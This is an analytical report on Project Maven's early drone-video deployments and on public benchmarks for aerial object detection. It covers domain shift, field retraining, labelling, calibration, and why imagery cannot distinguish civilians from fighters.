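That site may well have been the one where the operators disconnected the software. Government Executive placed the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, but Shanahan had told OTH Journal a few weeks earlier that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) reports that Lt. Col. Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said in May 2018 that the first one had gone to Africa Command, where staff retrained it six times in five days. This closely resembles Shanahan's six refinements in about eight days. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on Manson's reporting and writes that Maven arrived that December at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia,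 and also in the wars in Iraq and Syria. There may have been two trials with similar schedules, but it seems likelier that there was one, in Somalia, and that "the Middle East" was a loose or deliberately vague description.

Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because someone on the team knew a commander there. The operators complained mainly that the boxes flickered. The detector might find a truck in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the third.

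Even a fairly good detector produces this flicker. If it finds the truck in 80 percent of frames, at 30 frames a second, and the misses fall at random, the box appears or disappears almost ten times a second. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the flicker was probably slower, but an analyst still had to look past it for a whole shift. Tracking software is supposed to bridge such gaps, and Shanahan said that Maven tracked objects, but evidently it didn't yet do so well enough.

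The software also marked everything it could, whether or not anyone cared about it, and it fitted badly into the operators' older computer systems. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions that the early algorithms labelled some clouds as flying school buses. The analysts very quickly stopped using the software.

Maven then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them, in effect as free labour. This person persuaded them to try the algorithms again and helped adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

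In an article dated December 21, 2017, Allen wrote that the technology was getting strong praise from its military intelligence users. This is hard to reconcile with Manson's account, which is more convincing on this point because she had years of hindsight and hundreds of interviews, while Allen wrote within weeks of the first deployment. Manson's account may be biased too, since a dreadful start makes the people who later fixed the problems look better. But Shultz and Clarke, who had good reason to be kind to the project, also say that the first naval special warfare teams were not immediately impressed, although they could see its potential.

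Shanahan had predicted a rough start because analysts would distrust the algorithms, though the analysts in Somalia had more reason to than he expected. He told OTH Journal that for the first couple of months analysts would probably keep staring at the screen and save no time, even while the algorithms identified and tracked objects perfectly well. He compared them to pilots who had distrusted the head-up display for about an hour.

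Cukor accepted this risk deliberately. According to Manson, Cukor pushed minimally tested systems into real wars because he thought that using AI before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and build trust in it. He was partly right, as over the next few months the engineers learned a lot that they could not have learned in California. But at first, using the systems this early reduced trust in them.

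### Scrub, animals and domain shift

The software made so many mistakes partly because of domain shift. The team had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the area where the drones flew during the deployment looked different. Shanahan mentioned more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the training video.

A network learns whatever pixel patterns separated the classes in its training images. If nearly every small, dark, upright shape on pale ground in those images was a person, the network can do well in training by labelling such shapes as people, without learning how a person differs from a bush. In images of scrubland, it may then label bushes as people, perhaps with high confidence scores, because the scores depend on the same training.

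Animals cause a slightly different problem, because a detector with no "goat" class has to learn to draw no box around a goat. It learns this from training images in which people have left goats unmarked. Shanahan later said that Maven may not have had enough pictures of camels. The lack of buildings could also matter, since networks often use the surroundings as a clue, and a car is easier to recognise in a street than alone in the bush.

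Shabibi says instead that the team first used thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia for training. Shanahan's account seems more likely, because he gave it at the time and a detector trained on Somali video should have worked better over Somali scrub. The team may also have used a mix of old Middle Eastern footage and newer Somali footage.

The team ran into other kinds of domain shift. The images in civilian libraries were too clear to prepare an algorithm for smoke, haze and fog. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that the team had also tried running algorithms trained on ordinary video on infrared footage, without success. An infrared camera records heat rather than reflected light, so the same truck produces a different pattern of pixels.

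Maven's software could work well in one region and poorly in another. In Afghanistan in 2018 it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. It later improved there, and *Point, click, destroy* gives a success rate of 70 percent. But the rate fell to 30 percent when the military used the models in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. This drop is better documented than the rise from 60 to 80 percent, though "success" is no better defined. Any accuracy figure for Maven should therefore be given with its place and date.

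### Retraining in the field

The remedy was to collect examples from the new place and retrain the network. Floyd described a "train AI" button on the analyst's screen. If the software marked a palm tree as a person, for example, the analyst could press the button to save the frames just before and after the mistake. The team sent these out of the war zone to people who labelled them correctly. The algorithm's developer retrained the network on the new examples, and the team sent the updated version back to the field. Floyd said the team had expected this to take a long time but had managed it in about a day, or even less.

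This method corrects only the errors an analyst notices. A false box on a palm tree is easy to spot, but if the software and the analyst both miss a person under the tree, nobody presses the button and the error isn't used to train the next version. The method also stops working if the operators have disconnected the software.

Retraining a detector for one place can make it worse elsewhere, because fitting the new scenery changes the same parameters it uses everywhere. Floyd expected Maven to keep separate algorithms for different regions and let operators choose among them.

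Labelling was the slow part of the work. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, according to Allen, and the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January. At 30 frames a second, 150,000 frames make up only about 83 minutes of video. Labellers presumably chose frames from many hours of footage, since neighbouring frames are almost identical, but they can still have labelled only a tiny part of the archive.

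The archive was also in poor shape. Shanahan had counted on tens of thousands of hours of video from real missions, but much of it was on tapes that his staff had to fetch, and the military had thrown some away. Maven's engineers bought large hard drives, mailed them to units in the field and asked for their best data. Shultz and Clarke say that 50 or more of these drives were travelling around the world at any time. Staff copied each one by hand from system to system for sorting, labelling and training.

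Finding people to do the labelling was hard. Floyd praised airmen who labelled images while they waited for security clearances, calling their work "tremendous". But Manson told The Wire China she had been told that the military volunteers were inconsistent and not good enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Maven turned to contractors, who had to be US nationals with security clearances, and staff first removed sensitive or very graphic footage. Bad labels affect a detector's testing as well as its training, because testers score the detector against them.

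### What the software and the analysts each contributed

The software earned some trust during a live American raid, when an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Manson told Hendrix that even the person sent to promote Maven had thought until then that it would never work. Floyd said in May 2018 that the algorithms had picked up things the human eye missed "a couple of times already".

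A detector's strength is that it examines every part of every frame, whereas an analyst looks at one part of the picture at a time and can get bored. *Point, click, destroy* describes another case, in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

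These are anecdotes, chosen because they turned out well. Nobody involved has reported how many empty bushes the software marked as people in the same weeks. That number matters because a detector that marks nearly everything will sometimes mark a person whom others missed. In the shepherd test, the testers already knew that someone was in the clip.

A detector that is wrong more than half the time can still be worth having in a raid. An analyst needs only a few seconds to recheck a bush that the software has marked, but soldiers may die if nobody marks the person behind it. False detections are more dangerous when a commander may attack what the software has found. According to Shabibi, a vehicle was attacked at Barisha in Syria in 2019 after Maven detected it and people had missed it.

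Floyd's team let operators set this balance with a slider. Some might want to see only boxes scored at 80 percent or higher. Others might go down to 20 percent, accepting more false alarms for the chance of finding something a person would normally miss. A score of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, which is doubtful for software that had just moved to unfamiliar terrain.

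The analysts did nearly everything else. They dismissed the false boxes, worked out what a marked person was carrying or doing, and made the corrections used to train the next version. Shanahan called the arrangement human-machine teaming and insisted that it would augment analysts, not replace them. He doubted that the military had ever shown that such tools reduced the number of people needed. In the first months the software probably slowed analysts down, because they had to check the boxes as well as watch the video.

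This division of work depends on an analyst being able to watch the same video that the software processes, which is one reason Gorgon Stare was a harder problem. Gorgon Stare is a set of cameras, carried by the Reaper drone, that films entire towns at once. Shanahan called it a "PhD-level problem" because of the labelling, training and refinement it would need. He also told OTH Journal that analysts could not possibly look at the whole scene. An analyst watching ScanEagle video might see a person the detector had missed, but nobody would be looking at most of a town filmed by Gorgon Stare.

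False alarms grow with the area too. Suppose a ScanEagle's picture covers 200 by 100 metres and a wide-area camera covers a town four kilometres square, an area 800 times larger. A detector that shows one false box at a time in the small picture would, at the same rate per square metre, show 800 in the large one. Detection is also harder in the large picture, because the camera spreads its pixels over so much ground that a car may cover only a few of them. Shanahan said Maven was working on this with one of the best-known internet companies. He didn't name it, but it was presumably Google.

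Maven spread quickly despite all this. It reached more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, according to Kraus, though many potential users remained reluctant. Shanahan found that users became "cynical and disillusioned" if even a decent algorithm went six months without an update. By late 2019 updates came more often than a year earlier, but still far less often than the almost daily updates to civilian software.

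In August 2019 Gen. Mike Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said he was not yet willing to rely on information from Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Combat Commander Doesn’t Trust Project Maven’s Artificial Intelligence — Yet* (2019). He compared the software to a three-year-old with an iPad who sorts pictures into "car" and "not car" while a parent checks over the child's shoulder.

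## Public image tests: what detectors find and what they miss

Officials never properly defined the accuracy figures they gave for Maven, and most of the military's own test results are secret, so the best open evidence on what detectors can do comes from public benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule. Any researcher can run a detector on the images and publish the result.

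Public benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for military tests. xView and DOTA, two widely used sets of overhead images, label storage tanks but not battle tanks, and presumably few people in the pictures were hiding from the camera. Detectors may therefore do worse on military targets than public scores suggest. But an armed force can train on secret images of the exact launcher it wants to find, and can fly better cameras, which may make its detectors do better. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so public scores are better evidence of which tasks are easy or hard than of how well Maven performs.

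### Three sets of labelled images

xView has Pentagon backing. Staff of the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, and of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, released it in 2018. As Lam, Kuzma and colleagues explain in *xView* (2018), the images come from a commercial satellite and cover just over 1,400 square kilometres, a little less than Greater London. They contain about 1 million objects in 60 classes. Each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground, so a car is about 15 pixels long. A person would be about two pixels wide, and xView has no class for people.

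Each labeller handled one general category, such as trucks. Labellers classed a truck as a pickup only if they were sure, and otherwise labelled it a truck. Experts, including professional imagery analysts, then labelled a sample of each batch. A batch passed if its labels reached a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 95 percent against the experts' labels. A batch could therefore pass even if a quarter of its boxes matched none of the experts' boxes, so even a flawless detector would get less than a perfect score.

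*DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) contains 2,806 aerial and satellite images from Google Earth and other sources. Specialists labelled 188,282 objects in 15 classes, which include planes, ships and vehicles but also tennis courts and swimming pools. They drew a box around each object and tilted it to fit, because an upright box around a diagonally parked truck would also cover much of the truck beside it. DOTA-v1.5 adds labels for objects of 10 pixels or less to the same images. This more than doubled the number of labelled objects, to 403,318, according to *FGAA-FPN* (2026). *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) introduced the largest version, which has 1.79 million objects in 11,268 images.

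VisDrone is the closest of the three to full-motion video. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes its 10,209 still images and 263 video clips, all shot from small commercial drones over 14 Chinese cities. People drew more than 2.5 million boxes around ten classes of street traffic, including pedestrians, cars, vans and bicycles.

Testers on DOTA and xView normally use the common rule of an overlap (IoU) above 0.5. VisDrone's testers calculate average precision at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and take the mean. This stricter rule makes VisDrone scores look worse.

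### Scores then and now

| Benchmark | Early score (mAP) | Recent score (mAP) | Required overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0, tilted boxes | 54.1 (2017) | 81.8 (2026) | 0.5 |
| VisDrone, still images | 31.9 (2018) | 39.5 (2025) | mean of 0.50 to 0.95 |
| xView | 25.9 (2018) | 19.7 (2025) | 0.5 |

Progress is clearest on DOTA, where *RiO-DETR* (2026) and *LOGOS* (2026) report mean average precision of 81.8 and 81.3. Detection improved most for the objects that matter to an armed force. Between Xia and colleagues' first detector for tilted boxes and RiO-DETR, average precision rose from 35 to 83 for small vehicles, from 38 to 86 for large vehicles and from 37 to 89 for ships.

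VisDrone scores have risen much less. The winners of its yearly contests scored 31.9 in 2018, 29.6 in 2019 and 34.6 in 2020. The highest recent score is probably the 39.5 in *Dual-Stream Attention with Multi-Modal Queries for Object Detection in Transportation Applications* (2025). *DroneFINE* (2026) reports 38.4, and *LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reached 37.1 in October. The contests kept their test labels secret, whereas the 39.5 and the 37.1 come from images with public labels, so the real gain may be smaller still. Ordinary detectors, however, have improved a good deal more than the record. Some early entrants combined several networks to raise their scores, but a plain version of one popular network scored only 16.1 in the 2020 contest. The plain network that *LiG-DETR* started from scored 29.4.

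Small differences in score between papers mean little. Zhang and colleagues claim to beat a rival, Dome-DETR, by 6.7 points, but they give its overall score as 30.4 when the class scores they list for it average 36.0. Someone apparently shifted a column, and the true lead is about one point.

xView scores seem to have gone backwards, but the two tests used different set-ups. Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 11 detectors on it, and the best scored 19.7. One of the 11 was SSD, the design that had scored 25.9 in 2018, and in their hands it scored 9.7. So under the same conditions the best modern network did twice as well as the old one, and the way researchers cut up the images and trained the network mattered about as much. xView is still very hard. The best of the same 11 designs scored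 67.3 on DOTA and 73.7 on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images that contains only aircraft.

### What a score means for an analyst

Slightly misplaced boxes can lower a detector's mAP even when it finds the objects, so a score of 39.5 does not mean that it is wrong 60 percent of the time. In the earlier example of a small car, a box one pixel off each way had an overlap of 0.51, which passes at 0.50 and fails at the other nine levels. A detector that found every such car with the same one-pixel error, and raised no false alarms, would score 100 under DOTA's rule and 10 under VisDrone's. DroneFINE's score rises from 38.4 to 61.2 when only an overlap of 0.5 is required. The higher figure is closer to what an analyst would notice, because an analyst would not care about a one-pixel error.

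Fine-grained classes also lower scores. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes an xView detector whose testers required an overlap of only 0.1 and merged the classes of interest into three groups. It correctly detected 86 percent of aircraft, 78 percent of vessels and 77 percent of vehicles, and most of its errors were missed objects. A detector can therefore find about three-quarters of the vehicles even if it often confuses cargo trucks with utility trucks.

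A detector with high recall can also draw many wrong boxes. Hurt and colleagues' CO-DETR network reached a recall of 97.6 percent on RarePlanes, so nearly every aircraft got a box. Its average precision was only 68, because many of its boxes were in the wrong place or had the wrong class. On xView, the highest F1 score of any network, at its best confidence threshold, was 34 percent. Such a detector could, for example, miss two thirds of the objects and get two thirds of its boxes wrong. An analyst might still use it to decide where to look first, but not to count objects.

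### Why detectors miss objects

Detectors most often miss objects because they cover too few pixels. Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 62.9 on large objects and 27.6 on small ones, which by convention cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. *LEVIRDet* (2026) reports a similar gap for a detector tested on 159 classes, with scores of 66.3 for large objects and 27.9 for small ones. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the objects in VisDrone are small and about 5 percent cover less than 8 by 8 pixels. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) reports that small objects make up 69 percent of those in the validation images that researchers now mostly use.

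Detectors make the problem worse by shrinking the picture to save computation. Zhang and colleagues' network takes in 704 by 704 pixels, but a VisDrone image can be 2,000 pixels wide, so a car 20 pixels wide shrinks to 7. The network then turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one set of numbers, which mixes the car with the road around it. Doubling the width and height of the input raised their starting network's score from 29.4 to 37.4, a gain slightly larger than the whole rise in the best VisDrone score since 2018. But it also cut the network's speed from 52 images a second to 12. Their own design cuts the picture into pieces, enlarges and processes each piece, and then puts the results back in place. It scores almost as well at 18 images a second, still too slow to process every frame of 30-frame-a-second video on the graphics card they used.

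Scores on DOTA can depend heavily on whether the test includes tiny objects. LOGOS scored 81.3 on version 1.0 but 70.0 on version 1.5. The two versions use the same images, and almost the only change in 1.5 was the addition of labels for objects of 10 pixels or less.

Detectors do badly on rare classes because they have few examples to learn from. VisDrone contains more than 40 times as many cars as awning-tricycles, which are three-wheelers with a canopy, and Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 64.4 on cars and 18.7 on awning-tricycles. An older detector in LOGOS's comparison scored 78 on planes and 9 on helipads in the largest version of DOTA. Size and background can outweigh rarity. In the first xView tests, planes scored 67 and small cars 41, although cars were far more numerous, because planes are large and most of them stand on plain runways. A missile launcher at the edge of a wood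 is rare, and it is neither large nor on a plain background.

Some objects look alike. xView has eight classes of truck, and its first detectors scored under 1 percent on pickups despite having over a thousand examples, presumably because a pickup looks much like a car or another truck from above. The labellers also had trouble telling trucks apart, so they were allowed to use the general label "truck". *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) tested detectors on exact models of aircraft and ships. Existing methods did well on datasets with a few dozen fairly coarse categories, but less consistently on a larger one whose categories differ only subtly.

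Crowding causes errors in the step that removes duplicate boxes. If two boxes overlap heavily, the program treats them as duplicates and deletes the one with the lower score. Zhu and colleagues point out that in a tightly packed row of bicycles this deletes most of the correct boxes. A row of parked army trucks could lose some boxes in the same way, which would make the count too low. Boxes tilted to line up with the trucks help because they overlap less.

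The effect of shadow and cover is harder to measure because benchmarks leave out the worst cases. xView's labellers skipped objects that were less than about 20 percent visible. Crews have good reason to hide launchers under camouflage nets, but a score on xView is no evidence of how well a detector would find them there.

Viewing angle also affects accuracy, though its effect is hard to separate from that of distance. *CrossVL* (2026) reports that the same model scored 67.3 on pictures from the ground and 58.7 on pictures from the air, and attributes the difference to the many small, scattered objects in aerial pictures. The drop can be much larger for a network designed for ground-level photographs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, cites one detector that lost half its score on VisDrone. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target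 Detection and Recognition* (2026), training on VisDrone improved every type of detector on air-to-ground images but made them worse on ground-to-ground images. A unit may therefore need separate versions of the software for its drones and its vehicles.

### Training in one setting, testing in another

Maven's trouble in Somalia and the Philippines came partly from domain shift, and recent experiments have measured the effects of domain shift on detectors. Zhang and colleagues sorted VisDrone's images by weather and light, trained detectors only on cloudy scenes and tested them on all the others.

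| Test images | LiG-DETR | YOLOv13-L |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy (as in training) | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| Rainy (only 45 images) | 32.4 | 22.4 |
| Dusk | 30.2 | 22.9 |
| Sunny | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Foggy | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Night | 22.0 | 13.5 |

LiG-DETR lost more than a third of its score at night, and YOLOv13-L, a recent member of a popular family of fast detectors, lost more than half. Scores fell even in sunshine. YOLOv13-L scored 31.9 on cloudy images, against 29.5 for the plain network that LiG-DETR grew out of, but the ranking reversed at night, when YOLOv13-L scored 13.5 against 19.5. Someone who chose between these two by their scores in familiar conditions would have chosen the worse one for night flights.

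Night images are probably harder for any detector, so not all of this drop is domain shift. Separating the two effects requires a second detector trained on night images, which Zhang and colleagues did not report. Xia and colleagues made such a comparison in 2017 with two sets of aerial images. A detector trained on the other set scored 89.4 on planes and small vehicles there, but 53.6 on DOTA. The same design scored only 60.5 on DOTA even when it was trained on DOTA. So about 29 of the 36 lost points came from harder images, and only 7 from training on a different dataset. When they trained on DOTA and tested on the other set, training on a different dataset lowered the score by 13 points.

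Accuracy can fall more when the region changes. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) adapted a vehicle detector trained on images of New Zealand to images of Utah. With some rough labels from Utah, the detector reached an average precision of 75.4. The best method that used no Utah labels scored about 20 points lower. This fits the experience in Maven that a detector needs examples from the place where it will be used.

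Training on a very wide range of images is another remedy. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2025) trained detectors on AI-TOD, a dataset of tiny objects, and tested them on VisDrone without retraining. One older design scored between 11.8 and 17.6, depending on its version. A detector first trained on 1.2 million varied overhead images scored 29.5, and the paper's own very large network scored 30.7.

None of these experiments involves a change of sensor as drastic as Maven's failed switch from ordinary video to infrared.

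### General vision-language models

The detectors described so far recognize only a fixed list of object classes. A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text, so an analyst could in principle ask it about anything. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 such models on 10,738 overhead images of airfields, ports, barracks, radars, launch sites and other military sites in 24 countries. Several of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology.

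The best model at counting objects was right 63.5 percent of the time, and the average was 41 percent. Most questions in the benchmark are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. In practice, an analyst asking how many launchers are on a site would have no list of options to give the model.

The models were worse at locating objects. When asked to give the coordinates of a box around a described object, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 49.9 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 25.8 percent, and most of the others scored close to zero. Some of the zeros are suspicious. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored exactly 0.00 despite having the highest average over all tasks, which suggests that it wrote its coordinates in a format the scoring program was not written to handle. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it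 to write the descriptions of the objects.

Scores for image description measure how similar a model's text is to a reference text, not whether its statements are true. A fluent paragraph about an airfield can get a high score with the wrong number of aircraft in it. The best score of 90.9 therefore does not support the conclusion by Lai and colleagues that coarse description is fairly mature. DeepSeek-OCR, a model made for reading documents, scored 89 for its descriptions but averaged under 5 percent over all the tasks. GPT-5.4 had the lowest description score, 60.

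The models did better on other questions. GPT-5.4 correctly identified which object was to the left of or above another 93 percent of the time, and what had changed between two images 94 percent of the time. Newer models have come out since the test and may well do better on all of these questions.

Detectors that take written class names instead of using a fixed list have a similar weakness. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several on overhead images without retraining. The best had a recall of 24.7 percent and an F1 of 27.6 percent, which implies a precision of about 31 percent. Some others had an F1 below 4 percent. But DroneFINE, also a vision-language detector, came close to the VisDrone record after its builders adapted it to drone images. The general models seem to be limited more by a lack of training on overhead images than by a lack of basic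 ability.

### The tasks in order of reliability

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the best evidence for ranking the benchmarks comes from testing one detector on each under the same scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on VisDrone and on AI-TOD-v2, where the average object is under 13 pixels in size, and used the strict overlap rule for both.

| Object | AI-TOD-v2 | VisDrone |
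|---|---|---|
| Ship | 49.4 | – |
| Aircraft | 46.9 | – |
| Vehicle (AI-TOD-v2) or car (VisDrone) | 34.5 | 64.4 |
| Van | – | 43.6 |
| Truck | – | 40.0 |
| Person (AI-TOD-v2) or pedestrian (VisDrone) | 22.3 | 34.9 |

Detectors most reliably find large aircraft and ships, which have distinctive outlines and usually appear against concrete or water. On DOTA, RiO-DETR scores 84 for planes and 89 for ships under the looser overlap rule.

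Detectors find vehicles almost as well as planes when the vehicles cover enough pixels. RiO-DETR scored 83 on small vehicles and 86 on large ones, about the same as on planes. The gap is wider when objects are smaller. On the largest version of DOTA, which has many tiny objects, the older detector in LOGOS's comparison scored 78 on planes, 60 on ships, 55 on large vehicles and 43 on small ones.

Detectors identify the exact type of vehicle even less reliably. Scores for vans and trucks on VisDrone are over 20 points below those for cars, partly because vans and trucks are rarer in the dataset. These categories are also very broad. A military analyst may need to tell one model of tank from another, which none of the three main benchmarks tests. LEVIRDet's overall score of 60.1 on 159 classes is encouraging, but much of it comes from large objects.

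Detectors score lower on people than on any other object in the table. This ranking depends on the camera, since a low drone may show a person clearly while a satellite image shows two pixels. Unlike a truck, a person also changes shape by sitting, bending or lying down. VisDrone has a separate class for people who are not standing or walking, and Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 27.5 on it.

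Following a person or vehicle through cover is harder than finding one, because the errors add up. Suppose tracking software finds the right vehicle again 95 percent of the time after it passes under trees or a bridge. After 20 such gaps, the chance that it is still following the right vehicle is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. Benchmark clips are too short to measure this well. The longest track that Zhu and colleagues mention for VisDrone's video detection test lasts 1,255 frames, or about 42 seconds at 30 frames a second, while a drone crew may follow a car for hours.

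The evidence on recognizing activities is thin. Zhu and colleagues mention one public set of drone video with labelled human actions, which has 43 minutes of footage and covers 12 kinds of action. Even a correct label such as "carrying" would not show whether the object was a rifle or a shovel. Lai and colleagues tested whether models could infer what a whole site was for, such as training or logistics. The best model was right 67 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 40 percent and the average model 29 percent, even though a site stays still.

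None of these benchmarks tests the last step, telling a civilian from a fighter. The closest test is a question in Lai and colleagues' set about whether a facility is civilian, military or both. The small model Phi3-Vision scored 97 percent on it and GPT-5.4 scored 30 percent. Because the images show military sites, a model that nearly always answered "military" would score very well, so the 97 percent may not reflect any judgement.

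### Why pixels cannot tell a civilian from a fighter

A camera can record a truck's shape, which is enough to identify it as a truck. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on facts that his shape mostly doesn't reveal, such as whether he belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. A uniform is a good clue, but many fighters don't wear one, and the law protects a uniformed medic or a soldier who has surrendered. A rifle is a weaker clue, because in many places herders and shopkeepers carry them.

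Suppose a drone films 100 men in one district, each standing with a rifle beside a pickup. Seventy are fighters and 30 are herders guarding their animals. If the pictures look the same, a detector has to give all 100 men the same class. It makes the fewest errors by calling them all fighters, which misclassifies the 30 herders. A sharper camera or a larger network would help only if herders and fighters differed in a way the camera could see. If the next district had 10 fighters and 90 herders, the detector would make the fewest errors by classifying the same picture as a herder. A perfectly calibrated confidence score for "fighter" would have to fall from 70% to 10% between the two districts, even though the images are the same.

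More training data does not solve this, because labellers who see only the picture have to guess, and a network trained on their guesses will reproduce them. It might learn, for instance, that adult men near trucks are fighters. It would then score well on a test labelled by the same people, and nobody could detect the error from the score.

Images can sometimes show that a person is taking part in the fighting, as when a man fires a mortar. An analyst who watches a compound for a week may also see who brings weapons and who brings schoolchildren. But most of the evidence that separates fighters from civilians comes from other sources, such as intercepted calls, informants and knowledge of who lives in the house. A detector that receives only the image has none of these sources, though an analyst may.

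## The Air Force missile detector that was right 25 percent of the time

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test that an experimental target recognition program had failed. The program had done well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" with the second sensor's data, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

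The program's overconfidence worried him more than its errors. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, calling it "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

### What nobody published about the test

The Air Force has apparently published no other details. Simpson did not name the sensors or the developer, or give the number of images, the confidence threshold or the program's score in the first, easier condition. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the program less accurate.

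Both percentages are also ambiguous. If 25 percent was the program's precision, three quarters of its boxes were wrong and its scores were far too high. If it was recall, the program missed three quarters of the missiles. That wouldn't be evidence about its scores because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, a missed object has no score. The 90 percent could be the average score or the share of cases in which the score was high. The most likely reading, suggested by the phrase "confidently wrong", is that 25 percent was the precision and the average score was about 0.9.

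Later accounts added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the target to a surface-to-air missile. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One's report does not mention real conditions.

The closest public experiment supports the general's brief account, which would be weak evidence on its own. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize 155 human actions in drone video shot at angles up to 30 degrees below the horizontal, then tested them on views steeper than 40 degrees. One network's accuracy fell from 68 percent on the shallow views to 25 percent on the steep ones, and another's fell from 66 to 34. Both test sets had the same number of clips of each action, so the mix of actions cannot explain the drop. The camera may explain part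 of it, since the researchers used a different drone to shoot nearly a third of the steep clips.

### Calibration in numbers

If a calibrated detector gives 200 boxes a score of 0.9, about 180 should contain a missile and 20 should be false alarms. On the most likely reading of Simpson's figures, about 50 of the Air Force detector's 200 boxes would contain a missile and the other 150 would be false alarms.

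Researchers usually measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort boxes into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct boxes, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more boxes:

ECE = sum over all bins of (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

With all 200 boxes in one bin, the ECE is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, where 0 is perfect. ECE can hide a detector's overconfidence, because detectors often draw many boxes with scores near zero. Suppose the missile program also drew 10,000 boxes scored 0.01, and 1 percent of them were right. Its ECE would drop to about 0.013, even though the 200 high-scoring boxes would be just as overconfident.

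An analyst who reviews only boxes scored above 0.8 would see just those 200. This is a sensible way to save time with a calibrated detector, but here the analyst would expect one false alarm in ten and get three in four. Raising the threshold would not help if the wrong boxes score as high as the right ones. The analyst would also never see any missile that the detector scored low.

The harm is greater if staff combine the score with other evidence and nobody looks at the picture again. Suppose they intercept a radio call that is three times as likely when a launcher is present as when one is not. If they read a score of 0.9 as a probability, the odds of a launcher are 9 to 1, and the call raises them to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if detections with that score are right only 25 percent of the time, the odds start at 1 to 3, and the call raises them only to even, or 50 percent.

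A spot check would expose the failure quickly. Someone who can recognize missiles and examined five randomly chosen boxes would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding at least four correct. The check takes little effort, but somebody has to decide to do it despite seeing scores of 0.9 on the screen.

### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar images

Many detectors calculate a raw number, z, for each box and class and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

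score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A raw number z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.9. The raw number sums up how strongly the image shows the patterns that separated missiles from other things in training. It usually doesn't measure how closely the new image resembles the training images. A missile on its launcher may show a pointed nose and a row of wheels from an oblique angle, but little more than a long pale strip from above. If long pale strips counted heavily toward "missile" in training, a pipe could also score 0.9. This is only a guess about what happened in the Air Force program, but *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* found that models trained on ground-level photographs rely on side features, such as car wheels, that can't be seen from overhead.

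Training also pushes scores up. For a correct answer, a common loss function is −ln(score), which is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99, so training keeps raising scores on images the network already gets right. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined this effect in a related task, building 3D scenes from pictures. A network's confidence output, trained as far as the loss function allowed, was calibrated on the training pictures but overconfident on new ones.

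*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from overhead imagery. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image networks and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The networks classified whole images and did not draw boxes around objects.

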